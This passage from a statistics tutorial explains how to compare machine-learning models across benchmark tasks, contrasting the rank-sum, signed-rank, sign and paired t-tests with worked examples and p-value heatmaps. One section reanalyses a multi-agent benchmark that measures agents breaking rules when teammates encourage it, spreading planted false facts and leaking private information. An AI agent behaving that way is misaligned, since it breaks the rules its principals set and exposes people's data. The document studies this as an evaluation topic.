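A third option is to plot −log₁₀ p, the number of factors of ten by which p is below 1. A p-value of 0.1 becomes 1, 0.05 becomes 1.3, 0.01 becomes 2 and 0.001 becomes 3. This spreads out small p-values and gives them darker cells. The highest possible value depends on the number of tasks. With 5 tasks, the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 0.0079, so no cell can exceed 2.1. With 14 tasks, the limit is 7.3.

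On any continuous colour scale, the end points matter as much as the formula. If the plotting software sets the colour range from the data, the darkest shade goes to the smallest p-value in the grid, however large that value is. In the running example, that would be the 0.30 for C4.5+m+cf over plain C4.5.

### Published designs

Papers differ in what they put on the axes and in the cells, and figures that look alike can have opposite meanings.

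An early example is *New statistical potential for quality assessment of protein models* (Rykunov and Fiser, 2010), which compared 33 scoring functions that estimate how close a computer model of a protein is to its real structure. For each of 143 proteins, every function picked the candidate model it rated best and was scored by the true rank of that model, where lower is better. Rykunov and Fiser ran a one-tailed Wilcoxon test on each pair of functions. A full grid for 33 functions has 1,056 cells, one for each ordered pair.

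Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, asked five chatbots 20 questions and scored the answers on ten measures, four of quality and transparency and six of readability. Their heatmap has a row for each of the ten pairs of chatbots and a column for each measure.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues' Multi-Comparison Matrix can compare every model with every other, or only a few new models with older ones when the full grid isn't needed.

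| Source | Rows and columns | Test | What a cell contains | How to tell which model is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rykunov and Fiser | model by model | one-tailed Wilcoxon | the p-value, only if it is above 0.05 | the row model is the one tested as better |
| Ackerman and colleagues | pair by metric | t-test, z-test or McNemar's test | the p-value or effect size, only if significant; darker means more significant | red or blue |
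| Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues | model by model | signed-rank | mean difference, wins/ties/losses and p-value; colour shows the mean difference, bold shows p < 0.05 | sign and colour of the difference |
| Wang and colleagues | pair by metric | signed-rank, two-sided | −log₁₀ of the adjusted p-value | not shown |

An empty cell means a significant difference in Rykunov and Fiser's figure but no significant difference in Ackerman and colleagues' figure. Rykunov and Fiser wanted to pick out the functions that did not differ significantly, but a reader used to the other convention would take their figure to mean the reverse.

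The heatmap does not show which test was used either. Three of the four designs do not use the rank-sum test. Rykunov and Fiser do not say which Wilcoxon test they ran. Their null hypothesis, that two functions' ranks share the same distribution, matches the rank-sum test, although every function was evaluated on the same 143 proteins.

Grids by metric show when a model's lead depends on the metric. In the design of Ackerman and colleagues, a row with both red and blue cells means that one system is better on some metrics and worse on others. The number of rows grows quickly with the number of systems, and their full comparison of 15 systems would need 105. For large sets of systems, they recommend a different plot, in which lines connect the systems that do not differ significantly.

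### What the colour leaves out

A cell coloured by p-value can be dark even when two models' scores barely differ. Ackerman and colleagues compared 15 systems on CrossCodeEval, a code-completion benchmark, and found a significant difference in all 105 pairs. One pair was Google's CodeGemma-7B and Meta's CodeLlama-7B, whose simple averages were 0.5783 and 0.5768 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ranking pairs by p-value can also give a different order from ranking them by the size of the gap. On 108 data sets, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found that ROCKET led InceptionTime by 0.0041 in mean accuracy, with a p-value of 0.15. The variant H-InceptionTime led InceptionTime by only 0.0033, but with a p-value of 0.049. Their matrix shows the larger gap in a stronger colour and the smaller one in bold type. A heatmap of p-values alone would give the smaller gap the darker cell and leave out the size of both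 gaps.

A cell's shade depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the advantage. C4.5+m has a probability of superiority of 0.55 over plain C4.5, and the one-sided p-value from 14 data sets is 0.31. If 280 data sets gave the same spread of scores and the same probability of superiority, the p-value would be about 0.014, and the cell would change from pale to dark.

Sample size can have a large effect on which differences in a heatmap are significant. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, compared an Italian language model, EngGPT2, with 15 others and drew heatmaps of pairwise t-tests for individual benchmark settings. Each test's sample is the benchmark's questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science quiz with about 1,170 questions, EngGPT2 trailed the best models by 7 to 11 points when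 the models reasoned before answering, and the differences were statistically significant. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, GPT-5 nano solved 86.7% within eight attempts and EngGPT2 solved 50.0%. This gap of nearly 37 points was not significant, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of problems.

Many authors correct their p-values for the number of tests, which raises the values and can turn a dark cell pale. Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on EQIP, a checklist for patient information, and got a raw p-value of 0.014. They applied the Holm correction within each column, which multiplied this value by six, giving 0.084. On the −log₁₀ scale, the cell drops from 1.85 to 1.08, below the 1.3 that corresponds to 0.05. A reader can't recover the raw value from the colour, and if the caption doesn't mention a correction,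 the heatmap could show either raw or corrected values.

A two-sided p-value doesn't show which model scored higher, and neither does −log₁₀ p. In the same study, Grok 4.1 had higher average scores than ChatGPT 5.2 on all four measures of quality and transparency, while ChatGPT's answers were easier to read by all six formulas. Dark cells in that row would therefore favour Grok on the left and ChatGPT on the right, with no difference in colour. Adding a plus or minus sign to the value, or using two colours as Ackerman and colleagues do, would show the direction.

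### Combining several cells

Each cell is the result of a separate test, and readers go wrong when they join cells into groups or rankings.

A pale cell means that the test found no significant difference between two models, not that they are equally good. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2018) describe *chemmodlab*, an R package that compares models for predicting the properties of chemicals. In their example, the best of 18 combinations of model and input data had an AUC of 0.76, and a simpler, easier-to-interpret one had 0.71. Because the difference was not significant at the 0.01 level after adjustment for 153 comparisons, they call the two equivalent and suggest that a researcher could choose the simpler one. That may be a sensible choice, but the test did not show equivalence. Only 50 of the 3,311 chemicals were active, so the AUC estimates are imprecise and the test could easily miss a real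 difference.

Pale cells also don't divide the models into groups. A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A is significantly better than C. Demšar found this in the C4.5 data with a different test, at a significance level of 0.10. Plain C4.5 was significantly worse than C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf, but C4.5+cf did not differ significantly from any of the three. He called it "statistical nonsense" to say that C4.5+cf belongs both with plain C4.5 and with the two better models, and concluded that the data were insufficient to show which group it belongs to.

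Rykunov and Fiser ran into a similar difficulty. They list 15 scoring functions as not significantly different from one another, but then report a p-value of 0.007 between two of them, their new function and its simplest variant. The row for OPUS_CA, in the middle of their figure, is also odd. This function came ninth by average rank, yet the test placed it significantly ahead of most of its neighbours. It picked the best candidate for 79 of the 143 proteins, more than all but one other function, but made very large errors on some of the rest. These errors hurt its average rank but had little effect on the test.

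Even significant cells need not add up to a ranking. Consider three dice with the faces {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, and divide the numbers by ten to make them scores:

- Model A scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9.
- Model B scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8.
- Model C scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

A wins five of the nine pairs against B, B wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A. With three scores per model, each of these one-sided p-values is 0.50, so none is significant. If each model had 300 scores, with each of its three values appearing 100 times, the p-value would be about 0.008 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The heatmap would then have a dark cell for each of these three comparisons, and no order of the models would put all three cells above the diagonal. Sorting by the mean would not help, because all three models have a mean of 0.5.

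Three significant cells can form such a circle only with more than about 30 tasks per model. When three models beat one another in a circle, at least one of the three probabilities of superiority must be 0.62 or lower, by a known bound. With 14 tasks per model, a one-sided rank-sum test at 0.05 requires a probability of about 0.68, so the three cells can't all be significant.

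## What goes wrong when both models face the same tasks

Every p-value in the C4.5 heatmap comes from a test for independent samples, but all four versions of C4.5 ran on the same 14 data sets, so their scores rise and fall together with the difficulty of the data.

The *rank correlation* measures how closely two models agree on which tasks are easy and which are hard. Here it is the correlation between the 14 data sets' ranks by plain C4.5's scores and their ranks by C4.5+m's scores. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. For these two versions it is 0.996, because only cmc and rheum swap places.

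### How shared tasks change the variance of U

The normal approximation gives U a standard deviation of 21.8 when each model has 14 scores. Most of that variation comes from the possibility that one model gets easier tasks than the other. This can't happen when both models face the same tasks, so U varies less than the formula implies.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that models A and B each have one score on each of n unrelated tasks, and that both models' scores follow the same distribution. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be their scores on task i, and let F(x) be the probability that a score falls below x.

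1. The score aᵢ beats about nF(aᵢ) of B's scores, so a high score for A raises U, and a high score for B lowers it in the same way. For large n, U − n²/2 is approximately n times the sum of F(aᵢ) − F(bᵢ) over all tasks.
2. F(aᵢ) is the position of A's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Every position is equally likely, which gives a variance of 1/12. The same holds for F(bᵢ).
3. The difference F(aᵢ) − F(bᵢ) has variance 1/12 + 1/12 − 2r/12 = (1 − r)/6, where r is the rank correlation between the two models' scores.
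4. Summing over n tasks and multiplying by n² gives U a variance of about n³(1 − r)/6.

The test's variance formula, n²(2n + 1)/12, is close to n³/6 when n is large. The true variance is therefore about 1 − r times the nominal one.

A one-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result when U lies more than 1.645 nominal standard deviations above its mean. That distance equals 1.645/√(1 − r) true standard deviations, so false positives become rarer as r rises.

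| Rank correlation r | True variance as a share of the nominal one | Cut-off in true standard deviations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.29 | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.20 | one in ten million |

A test is *conservative* if its false-positive rate is below the stated level. *Robustness of the Wilcoxon Test to a Certain Dependency Between Samples* (Hollander, Pledger and Lin, 1974) proves that the rank-sum test is conservative in large samples when the paired scores are "positively quadrant dependent". Roughly, the two scores are high together, or low together, more often than if they were independent. Scores from two models on the same tasks will usually meet this condition.

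A negative r has the opposite effect and raises the false-positive rate. This might happen with two specialised models that each do well where the other does badly. In the extreme case of r = −1, the true variance is twice the nominal one and the false-positive rate is about 12%. Dependence among one model's own scores can raise the rate much further. In *Robustness of the one-sided Mann--Whitney--Wilcoxon test to dependency between samples*, Zielinski (1990) found that such dependence can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. Entering several runs on each task as separate scores creates this kind of dependence.

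### Differences that the test misses

A test that almost never gives a false positive also misses real differences. We can find how many it misses in the running example with an easy exact calculation. The large-sample formula is too rough for 14 tasks with a correlation this close to 1.

If plain C4.5 and C4.5+m performed equally well, which version got which of the two scores on each data set would be random. Swapping the scores within any row would then give an equally likely table. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to choose which rows to swap, and each gives a value of U. Over all of them, U has a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 21.8 in the ordinary test. The observed U of 108.5 is therefore 2.6 standard deviations above its mean of 98, rather than 0.48. Only 72 of the 16,384 tables give a U at least that high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0044.

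The ordinary rank-sum test gave a p-value of 0.31 for the same scores and the same U. The new calculation differs only in that it doesn't move scores between data sets. Demšar ran the signed-rank test on these two columns and also found a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

A more extreme case is a hypothetical model that scores exactly 0.07 below plain C4.5 on all 14 data sets. If two models were equally good, a given one would win all 14 comparisons about once in 16,000 tries. But the rank-sum test's one-sided p-value for C4.5 being better is about 0.06, because a margin of 0.07 is small next to the range of scores, 0.583 to 1.000. A margin of 0.08 on every data set would be just enough for significance. By comparison, C4.5+m's average lead over plain C4.5 is 0.015.

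Correlation between two models can increase power. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) reports simulations of matched pairs with correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The power of all three tests it compared rose with the correlation. This makes sense, since U varies less by chance while the real difference stays the same.

A high correlation between the two models' scores helps the ordinary rank-sum test only if the difference between the models is large, because the test uses the same cut-off as it would for independent samples. If a model's advantage is big enough to put the expected U above that cut-off, a high correlation makes a significant result nearly certain. If the expected U is below the cut-off, a high correlation makes a significant result *less* likely, because U varies too little to exceed the cut-off by chance. Comparisons between a new model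 and its close rivals tend to have an expected U below the cut-off.

### A benchmark with 24 unpaired tests on shared tasks

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, published a typical example. Their benchmark has 900 tasks for teams of language-model agents, and it measures four kinds of failure:

- how often an agent breaks a rule after its teammates encourage it to,
- how far a marked piece of data travels through the team before an agent drops it,
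- how widely a planted false fact spreads, and
- how much private information leaks from one task into the next.

The researchers ran 24 Mann-Whitney U tests in total to compare four models on each measure. All four models ran the same 900 tasks, so their scores are paired, but the Mann-Whitney U test treats them as independent samples.

Other parts of the design are sound. Each model has one score per task, with 226 to 232 tasks for each measure, and the researchers tested the measures separately. They also divided the significance level by 24, lowering it to 0.0021.

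Twelve of the 24 tests were significant, including those in which Llama 3.1 8B did worse than every other model on rule-breaking, data loss and false facts. Using an unpaired test gives little reason to doubt these results, because positive correlation between the models' scores makes false positives rarer.

The 12 non-significant results are harder to interpret. GPT 4.1 mini had the lowest leakage rate, 2.6%, against 4.9% for Llama and 4.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B, but the p-values for these two comparisons, 0.005 and 0.007, missed the corrected cut-off. If the test accounted for the correlation between the models' scores, then according to the variance formula, a rank correlation of only about 0.17 between GPT and Llama would bring their comparison under the cut-off. The comparison with Qwen would need about 0.23.

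Some evidence suggests that the models' leakage scores rise and fall together across tasks. When agents passed messages along a single chain, no model leaked more than 0.4% of the private information, but when they formed a branching tree, every model leaked between 6% and 12%. However, the team's layout explains only 3 to 12% of the variation in each model's leakage scores. Layout alone would produce a correlation well below 0.17, so the outcome depends on how much the scores are correlated for other reasons. A paired analysis of the task-level scores would settle the question.

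### When U favours the model that loses most tasks

In the examples so far, the rank-sum test favoured the right model and understated the evidence. It can also favour the wrong one. Consider two models with these scores on five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.30 | A |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | B |

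A wins four of the five tasks, but it wins only 10 of the 25 pairs that the rank-sum test compares, and B wins the other 15.

On the first four tasks, A wins 10 of the 16 pairs. Task 5 adds nine more pairs and outweighs the other four tasks, because B wins all nine. B's score of 0.90 on task 5 is higher than every score of A's, and A's score of 0.05 is lower than every score of B's.

With five tasks, the one-sided p-value in favour of B is 0.35, which is not significant. If each row stood for 20 tasks with the same scores, the p-value would fall to 0.007, and the heatmap would have a dark cell indicating that B scores higher, even though A would win 80 of the 100 tasks.

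B has the higher mean here, 0.38 against A's 0.22, but U can favour a model that has the lower mean and also loses most of the tasks. If A's score on task 4 were 0.99 and B's score on task 5 were 0.45, A would still win four of the five tasks and would now have the higher mean, 0.33 against 0.29. U would still favour B, by 14 pairs to 11.

This reversal is called Hand's paradox and has long been known in medical statistics. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) credits a 1992 paper by Hand with the observation that two natural questions about a treatment can have opposite answers: whether a random treated patient is likely to do better than a random untreated patient, and whether a given patient is likely to do better with the treatment than without it. U addresses the first question. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based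 regression* (2026) notes that the paradox can arise even in studies of identical twins, which are probably the closest medical equivalent to two models on one task.

The answers agree under strong assumptions. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) gives the example of a treatment that adds the same amount to every patient's outcome. Likewise, one model scored 0.07 below plain C4.5 on every data set, and U favoured the right model there, though too weakly. The five-task example breaks the assumption of a constant difference, since A leads by 0.01 on four tasks and trails by 0.85 on the last.

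A patient in a medical trial usually gets only one of the two treatments, so the trial can't show how the same person would have done on the other. Medical researchers therefore have to compare randomly assigned groups. Benchmark researchers can run both models on every task, and most score tables already contain both models' scores on each task.

### Different metrics in one ranking

The cross-task pairs in U are hard to interpret even when every task has the same metric, and they become meaningless when the metrics differ. A collection of chemistry tasks, for example, might use AUROC (called AUC in the running example) for yes-or-no predictions and a correlation or an average error for numerical ones. If a researcher puts all these scores in one column per model, the rank-sum test compares one model's AUROC on a toxicity task with the other model's error on a solubility task.

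The result then depends on arbitrary choices of unit. Suppose that model A has an AUROC of 0.80 on one task and a correlation of 0.75 on another, while model B has 0.70 and 0.78. Each model wins one task, but when each A score is compared with each B score, A wins three of the four pairs. If the researcher reports the correlations as percentages, 75 and 78, A wins only two.

Direction is a second problem, because a good model has a high AUROC but a low error. Suppose there are seven AUROC tasks and seven error tasks, and every error is smaller than every AUROC. Suppose also that all of model A's AUROCs are higher than all of model B's, and all of its errors are lower. If the researcher forgets to reverse the errors, A has the higher value in all 49 pairs of AUROCs, none of the 49 pairs of errors and half of the 98 mixed pairs. U is then 98, the value expected from two identical models.

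Reversing the sign of the errors fixes the direction, but the mixed pairs still weaken the evidence. A now wins 147 of the 196 pairs, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012. With a single metric, the same complete separation would give A all 196 pairs and a p-value of 0.000000025.

The dilution gets worse with more metrics. With 16 tasks spread evenly over four metrics whose ranges do not overlap, a model that wins every same-metric pair has a U of 160 out of 256. The one-sided p-value is 0.11, so no model in such a table could be significantly better than another at the 0.05 level. In general, if k metrics have separate ranges and equal numbers of tasks, the probability of superiority cannot exceed 0.5 + 1/(2k).

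Researchers can avoid these problems by testing each metric separately, as Mazumder and colleagues did, or by putting the scores on a common scale. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used a common scale in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, which studies whether language models judge a sentence differently when the name in it changes. They gave every answer a numerical weight, with positive values always meaning a desirable outcome. For each sentence, they subtracted the average score over all names and divided by the standard deviation before averaging across sentences and tasks.

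Putting scores on a common scale removes differences in unit and direction, but it does not make two models' scores independent. If a researcher rescales each task using only the two models under comparison, their scores always add up to the same total, so the rank correlation is −1. The false-positive rate of the one-sided rank-sum test then rises to about 12% when there are many tasks. If the rescaling uses five equally good models, the rate is about 7%. Elbouanani and colleagues averaged over far larger groups, such as 984 politicians, so the effect on their results would be negligible.

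### Where the unpaired test fits

The rank-sum test is appropriate when the samples are independent. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a guide to evaluating language models on software engineering, explains when benchmark scores meet this condition. Two models' results on the same problem are paired, so the default is the signed-rank test. Their scores from separate runs of the whole benchmark are independent unless the researcher has linked particular runs, and the default for independent scores is the Mann-Whitney U test.

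Ortin demonstrates the unpaired case by comparing Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite with the smaller open model qwen2.5-coder:7b on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In each execution, a model generated a solution to every problem, and Ortin recorded the share that passed the tests. Ortin ran each model at least 30 times and continued until the 95% confidence interval for its average was at most one percentage point wide. Gemini needed 30 executions, and Qwen, whose scores varied more, needed 67.

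Gemini solved 93.4% of the problems on average and Qwen solved 82.4%. U was 2,010, which is 30 × 67, so every Gemini execution scored higher than every Qwen execution.

Shared difficulty is not a problem here because it is the same in all 97 executions. A hard task lowers every score by about the same amount, so it does not make Gemini's fifth execution resemble Qwen's fifth more than any other. Only the random sampling of each model's output varies between executions, and the two models sample separately.

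The test shows that Gemini would very probably win again if someone repeated the experiment on the same 164 problems with the same settings. It does not measure how the models would compare on other problems, because the experiment used only those 164.

Cross-validation rounds usually fail Ortin's condition, even though they look like repeated executions. Both models normally train and test on the same splits of the data, so each round gives a pair of scores. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome of K rounds as K pairs of estimates in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. The pairs are not independent of one another either.

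The unpaired test also suits comparisons between different sets of tasks. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested how well seven language models write Python classes. They used 100 classes that researchers had written for an earlier benchmark, 200 from older open-source projects and 200 from projects newer than the models' training data. To measure how the sets differed in difficulty, they compared each model's pass rates on the three sets with Mann-Whitney tests. No class appears in two sets, so the samples are independent.

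All seven models scored 44 to 61 percentage points higher on the purpose-written classes than on either set of real ones. Only one model's results differed significantly between older and newer projects, and the effect size was negligible.

In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave the models the same classes with full, partial or no documentation. Each class then had a score under every condition, and the researchers switched to the signed-rank test.

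Different task sets are much less suitable for comparing two *models*. If model A's scores come from one paper's tasks and model B's from another's, the samples may well be independent, and the rank-sum test will have roughly the right false-positive rate for the null hypothesis of identical distributions. But a small p-value could mean either that A is better or that its tasks were easier. Randomly assigning tasks to models would rule out a systematic difference in difficulty.

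Running both models on the same tasks removes any difference between task sets, whereas checking that two sets look similar can miss one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, classes from newer projects averaged 188 lines of code and those from older projects averaged 74, yet a Mann-Whitney test on length gave a p-value of 0.26. When both models run on the same tasks, the appropriate test is a paired one.

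## Paired tests and the dispute over the signed-rank test

A paired test uses the difference between two models' scores on each task. Demšar recommended the signed-rank test for comparing two models over many data sets. Urbano (2026) argues in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that researchers who evaluate search systems should abandon it.

### Ranking the differences

The signed-rank test takes three steps:

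1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each task.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Equal sizes share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the tasks that each model won.

The table shows the first two steps for C4.5+m minus plain C4.5.

| Data set | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| adult (a sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
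| iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| cmc | +0.033 | 12 |
| rheum | +0.047 | 13 |
| lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

The ranks of C4.5+m's ten wins add up to 91.5, and those of its two losses to 10.5. The ranks of the two zero differences add up to 3, which Demšar splits evenly between wins and losses, giving rank sums of 93 and 12.

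If the two versions were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. With N tasks, either rank sum would then have mean N(N + 1)/4 and variance N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24. For 14 tasks the mean is 52.5 and the standard deviation is 15.9, so a rank sum of 93 lies 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.011.

Many programs drop the zeros instead of splitting them. That leaves 12 data sets and rank sums of 71.5 and 6.5, and the normal approximation again gives a p-value of about 0.011. Counting all possible sign patterns gives 0.007.

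The larger rank sum, like U, is a count of pairs. There are 105 pairs of data sets, including each data set paired with itself. The average of the two differences is positive in 93 of these pairs, with averages of zero counting one half.

The rank-sum test gave a p-value of 0.63 for the same 28 scores. It weighs the gain of 0.063 on lymphography against the full spread of scores across data sets, while the signed-rank test weighs that gain only against the other differences, where the largest loss is 0.008.

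The gap is just as wide for other pairs in the C4.5 heatmap. These p-values are two-sided and come from the normal approximation. When a pair has an odd number of zero differences, the calculation leaves one out, as Demšar advises.

| Comparison | Wins, losses, ties | Signed-rank p | Rank-sum p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m and C4.5 | 10, 2, 2 | 0.011 | 0.63 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5 | 11, 2, 1 | 0.016 | 0.60 |
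| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+cf | 9, 3, 2 | 0.030 | 0.61 |
| C4.5+m and C4.5+cf | 10, 3, 1 | 0.055 | 0.66 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m | 6, 5, 3 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| C4.5+cf and C4.5 | 7, 6, 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The rank-sum heatmap was uniformly pale. A signed-rank heatmap of the same scores would have three dark cells at the 0.05 level, before correcting for the six tests. Each of the three compares a version that tunes *m* with one that does not.

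Pairing has a disadvantage when there are very few tasks, because it limits how small the p-value can be. With N tasks there are only 2ᴺ sign patterns, so the signed-rank test's smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴺ. For five tasks this is 0.0625, so the result can't reach the 0.05 level even if one model wins all five. The rank-sum test's minimum with five scores per model is 0.0079. The signed-rank test's minimum is 0.031 with six tasks and 0.00012 with 14.

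### The paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. C4.5+m's average lead is 0.0155 with a standard error of 0.0054, so t is 2.85 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.014. A t-test that ignores the pairing has the same numerator, but its standard error is 0.060, eleven times as large, and its p-value is 0.80.

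Demšar had three objections to the paired t-test for score tables.

The first is commensurability. The t-test averages the differences, so Demšar's doubts about averaging scores from unrelated data sets also apply to it. The signed-rank test assumes only that a larger difference counts for more than a smaller one. Even this can fail when a table mixes AUROCs with errors measured in the hundreds, because the error tasks then get all the top ranks.

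The second problem is that the t-test requires normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 data sets. Normality tests are unlikely to detect a violation in samples that small.

The third objection is that outliers inflate the standard error. Suppose C4.5+m had scored a perfect 1.000 on lymphography instead of 0.838. Its average lead would be larger, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.014 to about 0.11, because the differences would be much more spread out. The signed-rank p-value would stay the same, since lymphography already has the top rank.

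Demšar acknowledged that the t-test is more powerful than the signed-rank test when its assumptions hold. A permutation test also uses the average difference but does not assume normality. It swaps the two scores within rows, as in the earlier exact calculation for U, and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For C4.5+m and C4.5, this gives a p-value of 0.007.

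### The sign test

The sign test counts only how many tasks each model wins. If two models are equally good, each should win about half the tasks. The test requires only that the tasks be independent, so it works even when every task has a different metric.

Demšar splits ties evenly here too, which gives C4.5+m 11 wins out of 14. By his table of critical values, this is significant at the 0.05 level. But a fair coin lands heads 11 or more times in 14 tosses with probability 0.029, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Dropping the two ties leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039. Whether the sign test is significant here depends on how ties are treated, although this barely affected the signed-rank test.

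The sign test is weak because it ignores the size of the differences. In this example, C4.5+m's two losses are among the smaller differences, which helps it in the signed-rank test but not in the sign test.

Some researchers make the sign test weaker still by counting only wins that are significant on their own data set. Demšar's counterexample is an algorithm that beats another on each of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could easily explain any one of those wins, but not all of them.

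| Test | What it uses | Main assumption | Two-sided p for C4.5+m and C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rank-sum | order of all 28 scores | independent samples | 0.63 |
| sign | signs of the differences | independent tasks | 0.057 |
| signed-rank | signs and order of size | symmetric differences | 0.011 |
| paired t-test | the differences themselves | roughly normal average | 0.014 |

### What happens when the differences are lopsided

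The signed-rank test assumes that, if the models are equally good, the differences are symmetric around zero, so a win of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Urbano's case is based on what happens when this assumption fails.

An artificial example shows the problem. On 50 tasks, model A scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 1.00. Model B scores 0.02 higher than A on each of the first 49 tasks, but on the last it scores 0.02, which is 0.98 lower than A. The two models have the same 50 scores in a different order, so their averages are equal even though B beats A on 49 tasks.

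The paired t-test gives a p-value of 1, because the average difference is zero. The rank-sum test also gives 1, because each model wins exactly half of the 2,500 pairs. In the signed-rank test, B's rank sum is 1,225 and A's is 50, and the p-value is far below one in a billion.

Urbano takes the null hypothesis to be that two systems have the same mean score over all possible tasks. By that standard, B's tiny p-value is a false positive. Adding tasks makes the problem worse if the differences keep the same lopsided shape, because the gap between the rank sums grows with the square of the number of tasks while its standard deviation grows more slowly, so the p-value tends to keep falling. The t-test improves with more tasks, because the average of many differences is approximately normal even when the differences themselves are not.

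Urbano blames textbooks for the popularity of the signed-rank test, after reviewing 25 of them. Eighteen described non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, as free of some kind of assumption about the distribution of the data. Only 10 discussed how the t-test behaves in large samples. A reader who used only one of the books would have had a roughly even chance of missing the symmetry assumption. Researchers therefore switch to the signed-rank test when they notice that their scores are not normal. Often the scores are not normal because they are skewed, and in that case the switch does harm.

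Urbano then simulated data in which the true mean difference was zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each setting and testing at the 0.05 level. With an asymmetric distribution, the signed-rank test gave false positives in 11.7% of samples of 50 tasks, 62.9% of samples of 500 and all samples of 5,000. The t-test's rates were 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%. Both tests' rates stayed close to 5% at these sizes when the distribution was symmetric but had heavy tails, several peaks or only a few possible values.

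Urbano examined how lopsided real differences are using results from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups submit search systems to be scored on a common set of queries. Each query corresponds to a task. The data covered 1,209 submissions and 53,703 pairs. Urbano measured the skewness of each pair's differences, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as one tail becomes longer, and then simulated differences at six levels of skewness taken from the results.

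| Skewness | Share of TREC pairs below this level | Signed-rank, 50 tasks | Signed-rank, 500 tasks | t-test, 50 tasks | t-test, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 14.1% | 75.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 49.3% | 100% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

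The rates of 11.7% and 62.9% fall between those for skewness 1 and 1.5, so they describe a pair more skewed than at least three quarters of those in TREC. For a typical pair, the false-positive rate is 6.1% with 50 queries, which few researchers would worry about, but it rises to three times the nominal significance level with 500 queries.

Some of the measured skewness is due to chance, since 50 differences drawn from a symmetric distribution will rarely look perfectly symmetric. But Urbano found more skewness than symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would produce.

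### The retrieval studies that favour the signed-rank test

Search researchers have argued about the signed-rank test since 2007, when Smucker, Allan and Carterette compared five tests on TREC submissions in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They judged each test by how closely it agreed with the permutation test, and on that basis advised researchers to stop using the signed-rank and sign tests.

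Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, objected that the permutation test also makes mistakes. If it misses a real difference that another test detects, Smucker and colleagues' method counts the correct detection as a false alarm.

They proposed simulation instead, because in a simulation it is known whether two systems really differ. For each TREC submission and query, they fitted a statistical model of the scores that the system gave to relevant and irrelevant documents. To simulate two equally good systems, they drew two sets of search results from the same model. To simulate a better system, they raised the scores of the relevant documents. The signed-rank test's false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%, and the t-test's was lower. The signed-rank and sign tests also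 detected real improvements more often than the t-test, the permutation test or the bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data. They recommended the signed-rank or sign test, the opposite of Smucker and colleagues' advice.

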